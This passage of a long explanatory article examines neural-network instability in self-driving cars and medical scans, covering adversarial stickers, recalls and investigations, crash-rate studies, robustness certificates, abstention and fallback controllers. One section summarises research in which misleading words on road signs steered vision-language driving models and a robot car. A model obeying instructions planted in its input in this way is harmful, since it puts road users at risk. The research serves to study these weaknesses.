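If frames are independent, a pattern that fools the detector in nine frames out of ten has about a 35% chance of fooling it in ten frames in a row. When Wang and colleagues accounted for the system's memory of earlier detections, the success rates of some published attacks fell from roughly 50–90% by the usual measure to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

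The same memory makes it easier to plant a sign that isn't there. A fake sign has to fool the detector only once, so its probability of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

or about 65% even if p is only 0.1. One false detection stays in the car's memory until it has driven past. A stop sign that appears from nowhere may be less dangerous than one that disappears, but a car that brakes suddenly on a fast road can also cause a crash.

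But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every pattern, and the car that failed has it. Real frames are also not independent, and memory gives no protection against a pattern that works at every distance. A detailed map that already shows the sign does not have this weakness.

### Signs that give orders

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text together, have a different weakness. Some developers use them to interpret a traffic scene or choose the next manoeuvre, and because the models can read, words in the scene may influence them as the developer's instructions do.

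In *CHAI* (2025), Luis Burbano and colleagues added signs with misleading wording to scenes shown to several models. DriveLM, a research model for driving, followed the wording in 81.8% of trials. A small robot car controlled by a general-purpose model also obeyed such signs in most trials. The signs were plainly visible, and a human driver would have found them odd but probably would not have followed them into danger.

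This large effect comes from a small part of the image and doesn't require the pixel-by-pixel precision of a classical adversarial example. But it is far from showing that a real car would crash. DriveLM doesn't control cars on the road, and in a commercial car other sensors and software checks can override a bad suggestion. Waymo uses a vision-language model to help interpret rare and complicated scenes, so it would be useful to know how its cars respond to such signs, but no public test has measured this.

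### A blue car, a towed truck and low sun

A road's appearance can change without anyone tampering with it. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, tested whether a driving model would obey a simple rule not to accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. They started with real road pictures in which the model obeyed the rule, then used an image generator to alter one feature at a time, such as the colour or type of the vehicle ahead, while keeping the rest of the scene.

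Changing only a vehicle's colour made the model break the rule in some pictures. Blue, green and teal consistently caused failures, and trucks caused more than any other vehicle type. A car's colour is irrelevant to whether one should drive into it, so this is a clear case of instability. But Mozumder and colleagues built their method to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur. The generator may also have left faint traces in the pictures that affected the model more than the colour did. In addition, the model was not a commercial product.

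Commercial self-driving cars have had trouble with unusual objects too. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same truck. Both cars ran the same software, which detected the truck but wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo recalled the software in all 444 affected cars.

Low sun, fog and dust affect many more drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, spent 17 months examining how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in these conditions. FSD steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching. Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, and FSD relies on cameras alone. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the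 crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect ordinary conditions that were impairing its cameras, or it alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improved warning system in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

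This is only partly instability, because strong glare is a large change that can wipe out the part of the picture containing the car ahead. It is more like a scanner failing to measure a lesion than an adversarial example. A more stable network would not recover the missing information, though radar might supply it. FSD apparently lacked reliable abstention. It should have detected that its cameras were not capturing enough and handed over to the driver in time.

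### Stopping for the bus, then driving on

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses. The recall documents suggest a cause other than a network failing to recognise the bus or its folding stop sign.

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the taxis stopped or slowed down for the bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo had designed its software to keep the taxis out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes calculated that a waiting taxi was blocking the bus and drove the taxi past the bus to clear the way.

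This was an error of prediction and planning, so a classifier with a perfect certificate for every picture of a school bus would not have prevented it. The older software had the same courtesy rule but did not make this mistake. A change in one part of the program had altered the behaviour of another, which is a good reason to retest the whole car after an update that seems minor.

Waymo corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The citations fell within about seven weeks. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles contained no stopped school bus, so citations per encounter with one would be a far better measure than citations per mile.

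Waymo's vehicles kept passing school buses after the correction. In December 2025 Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo about a letter from the Austin school district that listed 19 such incidents. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Both statements can be true if most of the incidents happened in the winter. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, and police do not issue a citation for every violation.

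One of the winter incidents had a different cause, a mistake by a remote human assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an empty Waymo in Austin on 12 January. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then referred the decision to a person, as one would want from an uncertain system, by sending an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

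### Detection or planning?

Outsiders often cannot tell which stage of a self-driving system failed. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.88 million Teslas after reports that FSD had run red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina. A car that runs a red light may have misread the light, assigned it to the wrong lane, or read it correctly and planned badly. Each fault needs a different remedy, and only misreading the light is likely to involve an unstable image classifier.

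NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition alleging, with links to three videos, that Tesla's driverless taxis drive too fast near schools. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate. Even if the allegation is correct, the videos may not show whether the car failed to detect the speed limit sign or detected it and didn't slow down.

A collision doesn't prove that detection failed. In January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked car in Santa Monica, California. Education Week (2026) reported Waymo's statement that its system had detected the child as soon as she began to emerge. If so, the incident raises a question about the taxi's speed rather than the stability of its labels: should it have been driving more slowly past a school with children and a crossing guard nearby?

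### How often do driverless taxis crash?

Counting crashes doesn't require working out which stage failed. Waymo has by far the most driverless miles in the United States, and its safety staff have published the most detailed comparisons with human drivers. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to the end of January 2025, with human drivers in the same cities and on the same types of road. A separate study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024) used insurance claims over 25.3 million miles.

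| Outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions | 96% lower | 87% to 99% lower |
| Airbag crashes between vehicles at junctions | 91% lower | 76% to 98% lower |
| Insurance claims for injury | 92% lower | About 72% to 99% lower |

The last interval comes from comparing Waymo's two claims with the roughly 26 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Chance could plausibly produce two claims if the true average were anywhere from 0.24 to 7.2, which would put Waymo's true rate between about 1% and 28% of the human rate. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because this calculation treats the 26 as exact.

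Kusano and colleagues also found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and did not do significantly worse in any type of crash. Waymo later reported a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes, which is consistent with these results.

Both studies deserve close scrutiny because Waymo employees wrote or helped to write them, and the company supplies the mileage. Koopman's warning about convenient baselines also applies. The human benchmark for injuries includes an allowance for crashes that nobody reported to the police, estimated at 32% of the total. The allowance makes human drivers look worse, but without it the 96% reduction at junctions would still be about 94%. Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, but in the insurance study they still had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with modern safety equipment.

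The difference is too large for these objections to account for. It is strong evidence that a car can contain networks with known weaknesses and still be much safer than human drivers in the places where it operates. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which are still too rare to compare with confidence, and about conditions the taxis rarely encounter.

It also isn't evidence about other companies. Waymo combines cameras with lidar and radar, chooses where its cars operate and has no driver to rely on. Tesla's FSD uses only cameras, works almost anywhere and depends on an attentive driver. Nobody has published a comparison for FSD with matched roads and independent mileage. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for the miles its cars had covered each month in each driving mode (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Without those figures, one can count crashes but not calculate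 a crash rate.

### Has anyone crashed a car with an adversarial example?

No public investigation has traced a crash on a public road to a deliberate perturbation. This gives some support to Gilmer and colleagues, who had argued that an attacker would be more likely to knock over a stop sign than perturb it.

Such an attack could have happened without being recognised. To identify one, investigators would need to run the same version of the software on the original camera images, and the public rarely gets anything close to that. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe federal crash records so heavily redacted that it is hard to learn what the system did. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Still, an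 attack that repeatedly caused crashes at the same sign would probably attract attention.

Accidental label flips are the more pressing gap. They certainly happen, as Tempe showed, but no company publishes how often. NTSB's second-by-second table covers a single trip that ended in a death. To find out whether flips are common and usually harmless, or rare and usually dangerous, one would need the same information from ordinary trips:

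- how many pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles the car tracked, sorted by distance, light and weather
- how often the label of each object changed, and whether the tracking history survived
- how many of those changes altered the predicted path or the car's own plan
- how many of them happened when the car was too close to stop comfortably

Companies could also replay stored recordings with a little realistic sensor noise added and count how many of the car's driving plans change. A regulator could guard against selective reporting by choosing the trips at random and inspecting the raw recordings.

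NHTSA took a step in this direction in July, when it asked Tesla for the greatest distance at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how many seconds pass between the first sign of poor visibility, the alert to the driver and the system switching off. But the request is part of an investigation into one company's crashes, and Tesla's answers may stay confidential.

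Label flips would be far easier to measure than deaths. Suppose a label flips at a dangerous distance in one of every 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. To estimate that rate to within about 20%, a company would need to record around 100 flips, which would take about 100,000 encounters. If its fleet drives two million miles a week and meets one pedestrian per mile, it would collect enough data in less than a day.

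## Can stability be guaranteed without losing accuracy?

Stability can be guaranteed with little loss of accuracy on tiny pictures. On full-sized photographs, a guarantee still reduces accuracy a lot. For scans, whether it's possible to have both depends on which measurements the scanner takes.

Only a proof can guarantee stability, and adversarial training does not provide one. Engineers can get a proof by building a network that cannot amplify changes in its input, by running an ordinary network on noisy copies of an input and taking the most common answer, or by calculating a network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. For scans, they can also choose measurements that determine the image.

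### Networks that cannot amplify a change

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper limit on how much a network can amplify a change in its input. In an ordinary network this limit is far too high, because the change one layer amplifies most is rarely the one the next layer amplifies most.

Brau and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to hold every layer to a constant of 1, so that the whole network cannot exceed 1 either. The best tables for this are orthogonal ones, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. The certificate then follows from the formula M/(√2·L) given earlier. With a constant of 1 and a margin of 0.5 between the top two scores, no change of Euclidean length up to

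0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35

can flip the answer. The software gets this number from a single ordinary run of the network.

A large margin does not guarantee stability unless the network's Lipschitz constant is also limited. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of only about 0.07 to the picture flipped its label. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24, meaning that no smaller change could flip its label.

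Guaranteeing stability makes a network harder to design and train. The developer has to train for large margins and keep the tables orthogonal after every adjustment. Convolutions, the standard layers for images, fit this scheme badly. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it merely shifts the picture, possibly reversing its sign. Its network therefore uses shifts, moving a quarter of its features one position up, down, left or right in each block so that neighbouring parts of the picture mix. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Attention fits even worse, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

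LipNeXt has up to two billion weights, far more than earlier networks of this kind. The table shows its best results. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Radii are measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Pictures | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.14 |
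| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.14 |
| ImageNet, trained for larger changes | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

On CIFAR-10, 92.7% is close to the 94.1% that Crawford and colleagues got from ordinary training. On ImageNet, 57.0% is more than 20 points below the accuracy of the best robust classifier that Reznik and colleagues listed, though that classifier has no certificate.

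Larger networks alone will probably not close that gap soon. Doubling a network from one billion to two billion weights added about one point to both ImageNet figures at the smaller radius. Another network with only 86 million weights, trained with extra artificial pictures, had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy. More training data helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling it adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. There may also be tasks where no amount of data is enough, since Bastounis and colleagues proved that for some tasks every accurate network of a fixed size is unstable.

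A certificate can also be wrong because of errors in the program that calculates it. According to Brau and colleagues, a formal check of the software for GloRo, another Lipschitz-based method, uncovered serious flaws. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, but more digits had damaging perturbations within that radius than this result allows. One common source of error is the procedure for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large.

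### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with any existing classifier. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so each label's share of the results can only change gradually, however erratic the classifier is.

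Let σ be the typical size of the noise on each input number, and let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of the two most common labels. The certified radius is

(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 0.99 it gives 2.33, and for 0.01 it gives −2.33. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65 ≈ 1.16.

Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the software estimates them from a sample, and the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that the true probability of that label is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies, which take a hundred times as much computing, the radius is 1.91, only about 55% larger.

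Hu and colleagues object that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that a false certificate in up to one case in 1,000 is unacceptable where security is critical. The objection to false certificates seems too strict for medicine, because diagnostic programs make ordinary mistakes far more often than that. The number of runs is a serious problem for cars, because certifying ten camera frames a second at 10,000 runs each would take 100,000 runs a second.

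Noise of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 nearly hides a picture, so the classifier loses accuracy unless something removes the noise first. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues removed it with a ready-made diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. LipNeXt, whose guarantee is absolute, certifies 41.2% at less than a third of that radius. So on large photographs, a guarantee with a small chance of being wrong loses much less accuracy than an absolute one.

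### Computing every output at once

Bound propagation starts from a range for every input number and calculates, layer by layer, which values each unit of the network could take. If the lowest possible score of the winning label is higher than the highest possible score of every other label, no input within these ranges can change the answer.

The simplest way to prove stability, which bounds each unit separately, is often too cautious. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units compute u = 2x and v = 2x − 0.3, and label A leads label B by u − v. Then u lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and v between 0.5 and 0.9. Combining the lowest u with the highest v gives a lead of 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1, so the method cannot rule out a flip to label B. But u and v always change by the same amount, so the lead is always 0.3. Methods that track how each unit depends on the input can prove this.

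Verification tools struggle with units that replace negative numbers with zero. If such a unit could be either positive or zero within the range being checked, a tool can examine the two cases separately. With 30 undecided units there are more than a billion combinations, although a good tool can dismiss many of them together. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) explain in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that complete tools always reach an answer eventually but can take exponentially long. Incomplete tools are faster but fail to prove some true claims, especially for deeper networks and larger perturbations. Checking similar images together cut one analysis from 24 hours to 6, but the networks involved only classified digits and CIFAR-10 pictures.

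An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won, and second place went to Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, a suitable penalty for tools that issue guarantees.

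The largest network in the 2026 contest was VGG16, a well-known image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of its 18 problems changed a single pixel, while others changed every pixel. The two vision transformers had at most 76,000 weights and were about 60% accurate on CIFAR-10, and the tools only had to handle changes of 1/255. Three networks for recognising traffic signs had between 0.9 and 1.8 million weights. Bound propagation is most convincing for small networks with few inputs, such as the contest's aircraft collision network, which has five inputs and 13,000 weights.

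Proofs that assume exact arithmetic can also fail because computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues point out that the earlier rules allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a claim, another could refute it, and the judges could in principle accept both answers. They tightened the rules in 2026 but could not remove the problem for inputs extremely close to where the label changes.

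### Scans with a limit on the error

Image reconstruction needs a different guarantee because it outputs an image instead of a label. FIRENETs, the networks Colbrook, Antun and Hansen introduced alongside their 2022 theorem, provide one if the scanner meets a condition.

The condition is the robust null space property mentioned earlier. Roughly, it requires the measurements of any two sparse images to differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the images. The two-pixel scanner fails this condition because the images (0.01, 0) and (0, 1), which each have only one non-zero pixel, give the same measurement, 0.01. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* describes a random way of choosing the kind of measurements MRI makes that satisfies the condition with high probability.

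A FIRENET carries out the steps of a classical optimisation method, one after another, as the layers of a network. In simplified form, its error is at most

C · (η + s + rⁿ),

where η is the measurement error, s is the distance between the true image and the nearest sparse one, n is the number of layers, and r is a number below 1. Doubling the measurement error therefore at most doubles its share of the limit. The last term shrinks quickly. If every few layers halve it, ten such groups reduce it about a thousandfold and twenty reduce it about a millionfold, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy one wants.

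Colbrook and colleagues searched for worst-case perturbations for a FIRENET in the same way as for AUTOMAP, the network that had lost a faint heart from a brain image. With the same image and sampling, the FIRENET remained stable.

The loss of accuracy comes from s, because fine texture that a few numbers can't describe counts as error, and adding layers does not remove it. Genzel and colleagues' results on knee scans suggest how much this might matter, since the trained network made smaller errors there than a classical method that also assumes a simple image. The guarantee also applies only to a particular way of sampling, so a proof for random sampling doesn't cover hospital scans that skip regularly spaced lines of measurements. Colbrook and colleagues themselves don't consider FIRENETs a final answer.

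### How large can a hallucination be?

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, David Iagaru and three colleagues, including Gottschling and Hansen, start their analysis with the scanner. They calculate how wrong any method could be, rather than proving that one method is stable.

Take all the realistic images that could have produced a given set of measurements, allowing for noise, and let D be the distance between the two most different ones. Call a method consistent if scanning its image would give back the measurements to within the noise. Iagaru and colleagues prove two limits:

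- A consistent method that only produces realistic images cannot hallucinate a detail larger than D.
- If such a method settles on nearly the same image every time, it will hallucinate details of sizes up to D/2 for some patient and some noise. The same is true of a method whose output hardly changes with the noise, whether or not it is consistent.

Suppose the two-pixel scanner's only realistic images are the blank one and the one with a bright second pixel, which give measurements of 0 and 0.01. If the noise stays below 0.005, no measurement fits both images, so D is 0 and a method can always be right. If the noise can exceed 0.005, a measurement of 0.005 fits both, and D rises to 1. Better software can't lower D, so the hospital needs a quieter scanner or another measurement.

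This also means that jittering, the remedy described earlier for unstable reconstruction, does not prevent hallucinations, because it produces the steady output that the second result covers. A method can fall outside that result by returning several widely different images. Showing a radiologist one image with the spot and one without it might be the most honest way to report an ambiguous scan.

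The upper limit is hard to use in practice. Calculating D exactly requires every realistic image, and a hospital has only a finite collection, so any error in its estimate will make D too low. In a collection of more than 16,500 brain images, the researchers found no two whose measurements were close enough for noise to explain the difference. They made 2,000 pairs of their own by replacing the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, and kept 1,686. A standard network's error was usually above D/2 but of the same order of magnitude, and D did not work as an upper limit. They also simulated eightfold acceleration with a single receiver coil. Hospital scanners have several, which supply more information, so their true limits are probably lower.

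### What the certificates leave out

The certificates for classifiers cover a ball, meaning every input within a certain distance of the original. For large photographs, that ball is tiny. Brightening every value in a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 1% of the full range is a change of length

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9.

That is almost four times the largest radius in the LipNeXt table. Rain on the lens or a patient's movement will usually change the image far more. Even rounding colours to 256 levels, as cameras routinely do, typically changes such a photograph by about 0.44, three times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of pictures.

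Rounding is harmless in practice because random errors rarely line up in a damaging direction. Under Fawzi and colleagues' rule, a classifier certified to withstand every change of length 0.14 should typically withstand random noise hundreds of times larger. The rule does not cover rain or movement, because they cause structured changes.

A ball can also be too large. Suppose a small lesion appears on a scan as a spot of 3 by 3 pixels, each 0.3 brighter than before. The length of this change is √9 × 0.3 = 0.9. If a program calls the scan without the spot healthy, with a certificate of radius 1, it is guaranteed to call the scan with the spot healthy too, and so to miss the lesion.

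Certificates for text have a similar problem. Brau and colleagues describe certificates that cover a certain number of edits. But deleting "no" from "no chest pain" is a single edit that reverses the meaning, while a harmless paraphrase may change every word.

Wrong answers can have certificates too. Certified accuracy leaves them out because the testers know the right answers, which the clinic does not.

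### Certificates for rotation, brightness and rain

Defenders of certificates reply that a certificate doesn't have to cover a ball. Brightness changes and rotations each depend on a single number. A tool can divide the possible angles into thousands of short intervals and use bound propagation to prove that the label stays the same in each. This can cover changes far outside any certified ball. Brightening the photograph above by 10% is a change of length 39, but the tool only has to check the images along a line, not every image within that distance. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen cite several tools that handle geometric changes.

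This is a good reply for changes that have a simple formula. Rain has no such formula, but a network that generates images can be used instead. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a generator that turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance and the other four vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the true distance for small ranges of all five numbers. The largest of these combined networks has 68 million weights, although the images are at most 64 by 64 pixels. Such a proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so it gives no guarantee for driving in spray from a lorry if the generator never draws spray.

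Other methods put an upper limit on the share of changes that flip the answer, rather than ruling out every such change. If 3,000 randomly chosen perturbations leave a label unchanged, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of such perturbations would flip it. This works for a network of any size and for any kind of change that a tester can sample, including recorded scanner noise. Mu and Lim argue that the usual versions are hard to interpret because the user has to choose both a tolerable share of failures and a confidence level. They propose a single measure based on a statistical test instead.

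The weighted sum from the first section would pass this test easily, although someone who chose the perturbation could still flip its label. The probabilistic guarantee may be the more useful one for a scanner, where nobody chooses the noise, as long as the sampled noise resembles the scanner's actual noise. It is not enough for a stop sign, because a stranger can choose the perturbation by putting stickers on it.

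## What putting trust first would require before deployment

Certificates cover only some changes, and the failure rate of a whole system becomes clear only after long use. A developer who puts trust first therefore needs other evidence before release. Hansen and Colbrook did not give a procedure for getting it. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Hansen described current practice as partly guesswork, saying, "You try something, and if it doesn't work, you add more stuff". Colbrook was most worried about areas where people need a guarantee.

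In engineering terms, putting trust first would roughly require the developer to state which changes must not alter the output, and to test that they don't. The system would also need to be able to decline to answer, with a safer fallback taking over when it does. The developer would then make a written case that the whole system is safe, and keep checking after release. Engineers already do each of these things in some settings, but each has a weakness.

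### Writing down what must not change the answer

Nobody can test a claim such as "robust to noise". A testable version would be that two exposures of the same breast, taken minutes apart, lead to the same recall decision for at least 99% of women. For a program that reads mammograms, the list might begin like this:

| Change to the input | What the output should do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
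| Second exposure of the same breast | Lead to the same decision | Repeat exposures of a phantom, or stored images with realistic noise added |
| Another make of machine | Flag a similar share of comparable women | Stored images from each make |
| Worst-case change of up to 1/255 | Lead to the same decision | Gradient search |
| Small lump added | Give a higher score | Lumps inserted into stored healthy images |

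The last row would catch a program that is too stable.

The pass mark determines how much testing the developer has to do. By the rule of three, 300 pairs of images without a conflicting decision would support the 99% claim. If one pair conflicts, the developer needs about 470 pairs to make the same claim.

Worst-case searches take little computing, so developers have no good reason to skip them, but interpreting a failure takes more judgement because its meaning depends on the setting. Where someone might tamper with the input, a damaging perturbation should count as a failed test. For a scanner, the search is more useful for finding which kinds of change are dangerous, so that the developer can then measure how often the scanner produces them.

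A stability specification can list only the changes that somebody thought of. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and a specification by the same team would probably have had the same gap. Incident reports can help fill such gaps later, as happened with lost tracking histories after the Tempe crash.

### Letting the system decline to answer

Colbrook's demand for honesty about errors leads to abstention, in which the system gives no answer and passes the case to a person or a fallback. Usually, the system abstains when its own confidence score falls below a set cutoff.

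Suppose a program reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The hospital sends the 2,000 scans the program is least confident about to a radiologist, and these include 300 of the errors. The program is left with 8,000 scans and 200 errors, or 2.5%. Sending 2,000 scans at random would have caught only about 100 errors and left the rate at 5%, so the confidence score is useful.

Patients gain less than the halved error rate suggests, because radiologists still have to read the deferred scans, which are probably harder than average. If radiologists misread 10% of these, they add 200 errors, for a total of 400 in 10,000, or 4%. They also spend time on 1,700 scans that the program had read correctly.

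Instability can also make the confidence score unreliable. The cervix model described earlier scored both of its opposite answers as almost certain, so a cutoff would have deferred neither picture. If such instability lifted 100 of the 300 caught errors above the cutoff, and 100 correctly read scans were deferred instead, the 8,000 scans the program keeps would contain 300 errors, or 3.75%. An attacker can cause this deliberately by searching for a change that flips the label, then continuing the search to raise the wrong label's score.

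A partial remedy is to run the program several times on slightly altered copies of the scan and defer the case if the answers differ. If the program gives the less common answer for 20% of the copies, five runs will reveal a disagreement about 67% of the time, and ten runs about 89%. This doesn't help if the program is consistently wrong.

The cutoff also needs checking at each hospital, because if scores shift with the make of machine, as in the Swiss mammography data, the share of deferred cases will change too.

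### The consistent reasoning paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, including Hansen, argue in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) that for some problems abstention is a logical necessity. They start with a chemotherapy patient who needs one unit of a drug in total, as quickly as possible, from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second. The problem is to decide how long each treatment should last. If a₁ = 1/10 and a₂ = 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. This is a word-problem version of the two-number problem from the discussion of the 2022 theorem.

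One can describe the same rate in many ways, such as "1/2", "1 divided by 2" or a computer program that prints ever better approximations to it. An AI reasons consistently, in the paper's sense, if it gives a correct answer however the question describes the numbers. Bastounis and colleagues then prove the following:

- If each problem comes with only one fixed description, an AI exists that always answers correctly.
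- If the AI has to accept every description and always give an answer, it will be wrong infinitely often, however much memory and time it has.
- No second program can reliably detect these errors. Even a checker that makes random choices can't do better than a coin toss on every input.

One can make an AI that always answers choose the wrong treatment by putting a copy of its program inside the question. The description of the two treatments' rates prints identical digits for both while it runs the copy to find out which treatment the AI will choose. It then prints digits that make the other treatment faster. In the programming language MATLAB, such a question is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program.

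The solution is a time limit. The AI compares the two rates digit by digit for up to M minutes. If it finds a difference, it outputs "I know" and the answer with a proof. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know". Given enough time, it will solve every problem in the collection except the one where the rates are exactly equal. It never finds a difference in that problem, so it always outputs "I don't know", even though any division of the dose between the treatments would be correct.

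Bastounis and colleagues prove that the AI can't work out in advance which questions to decline, so it can't do without the time limit. They call the division between the questions an AI answers and those it declines its "I don't know" function. In this example, no program can compute that function outright. A program can only approach it from one side, because more time may change "I don't know" to "I know" but never the reverse.

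The theorem has little direct bearing on a program that reads mammograms. It depends on questions of unlimited length, whereas a mammogram has a fixed number of pixels. The errors may also be harmless, since two rates that differ only in a very late digit give treatments of almost the same length. The theorem also defines a trustworthy AI as one that never answers incorrectly, which is a far stricter standard than hospitals set for their doctors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the paradox to argue that benchmarks should reward abstention, but it does not apply the theorem to language models, because it does not claim that current models reason consistently in the formal sense.

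The claim that an AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" rules out only a checker that beats chance on every possible input. A confidence score can still be right most of the time on the scans a hospital sees, as in the example with 10,000 scans. The claim does support a practical design rule, which is to limit the system's effort and have it answer "I don't know" by default when it reaches that limit.

### Falling back on something simpler

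Declining to answer is not enough in a moving car, where something has to control the brakes. Engineers often use the simplex architecture, which they first devised for trying out complicated new controllers on dangerous equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply it to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. It has three parts:

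- a high-performance controller, here the neural network, which normally runs the system
- a safe controller, which can do little more than stop or keep the system steady, but which engineers can analyse fully
- a monitor, which watches the system and switches to the safe controller when it sees danger

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second whose safe controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. It needs

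20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 43 metres

to stop. If an obstacle is 43 metres ahead, the monitor must take over at once. If it waits until the obstacle is 30 metres away, the car will hit it at about 12.6 metres per second, or 28 miles per hour.

For a balancing pendulum, Nesti and colleagues calculated the positions and speeds from which the safe controller is certain to recover, and the monitor let the network control the pendulum only within those limits. This calculation does not depend on the network's own robustness. For a small rover, they used simpler limits on speed and on distance from obstacles. They ran the network and the safe controller in isolated parts of one chip so that an attack on the network's software would not spread to the safe controller. The safe controller could also take over if the network responded too late. The fallback worked in both experiments, but both were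 much simpler than driving in city traffic.

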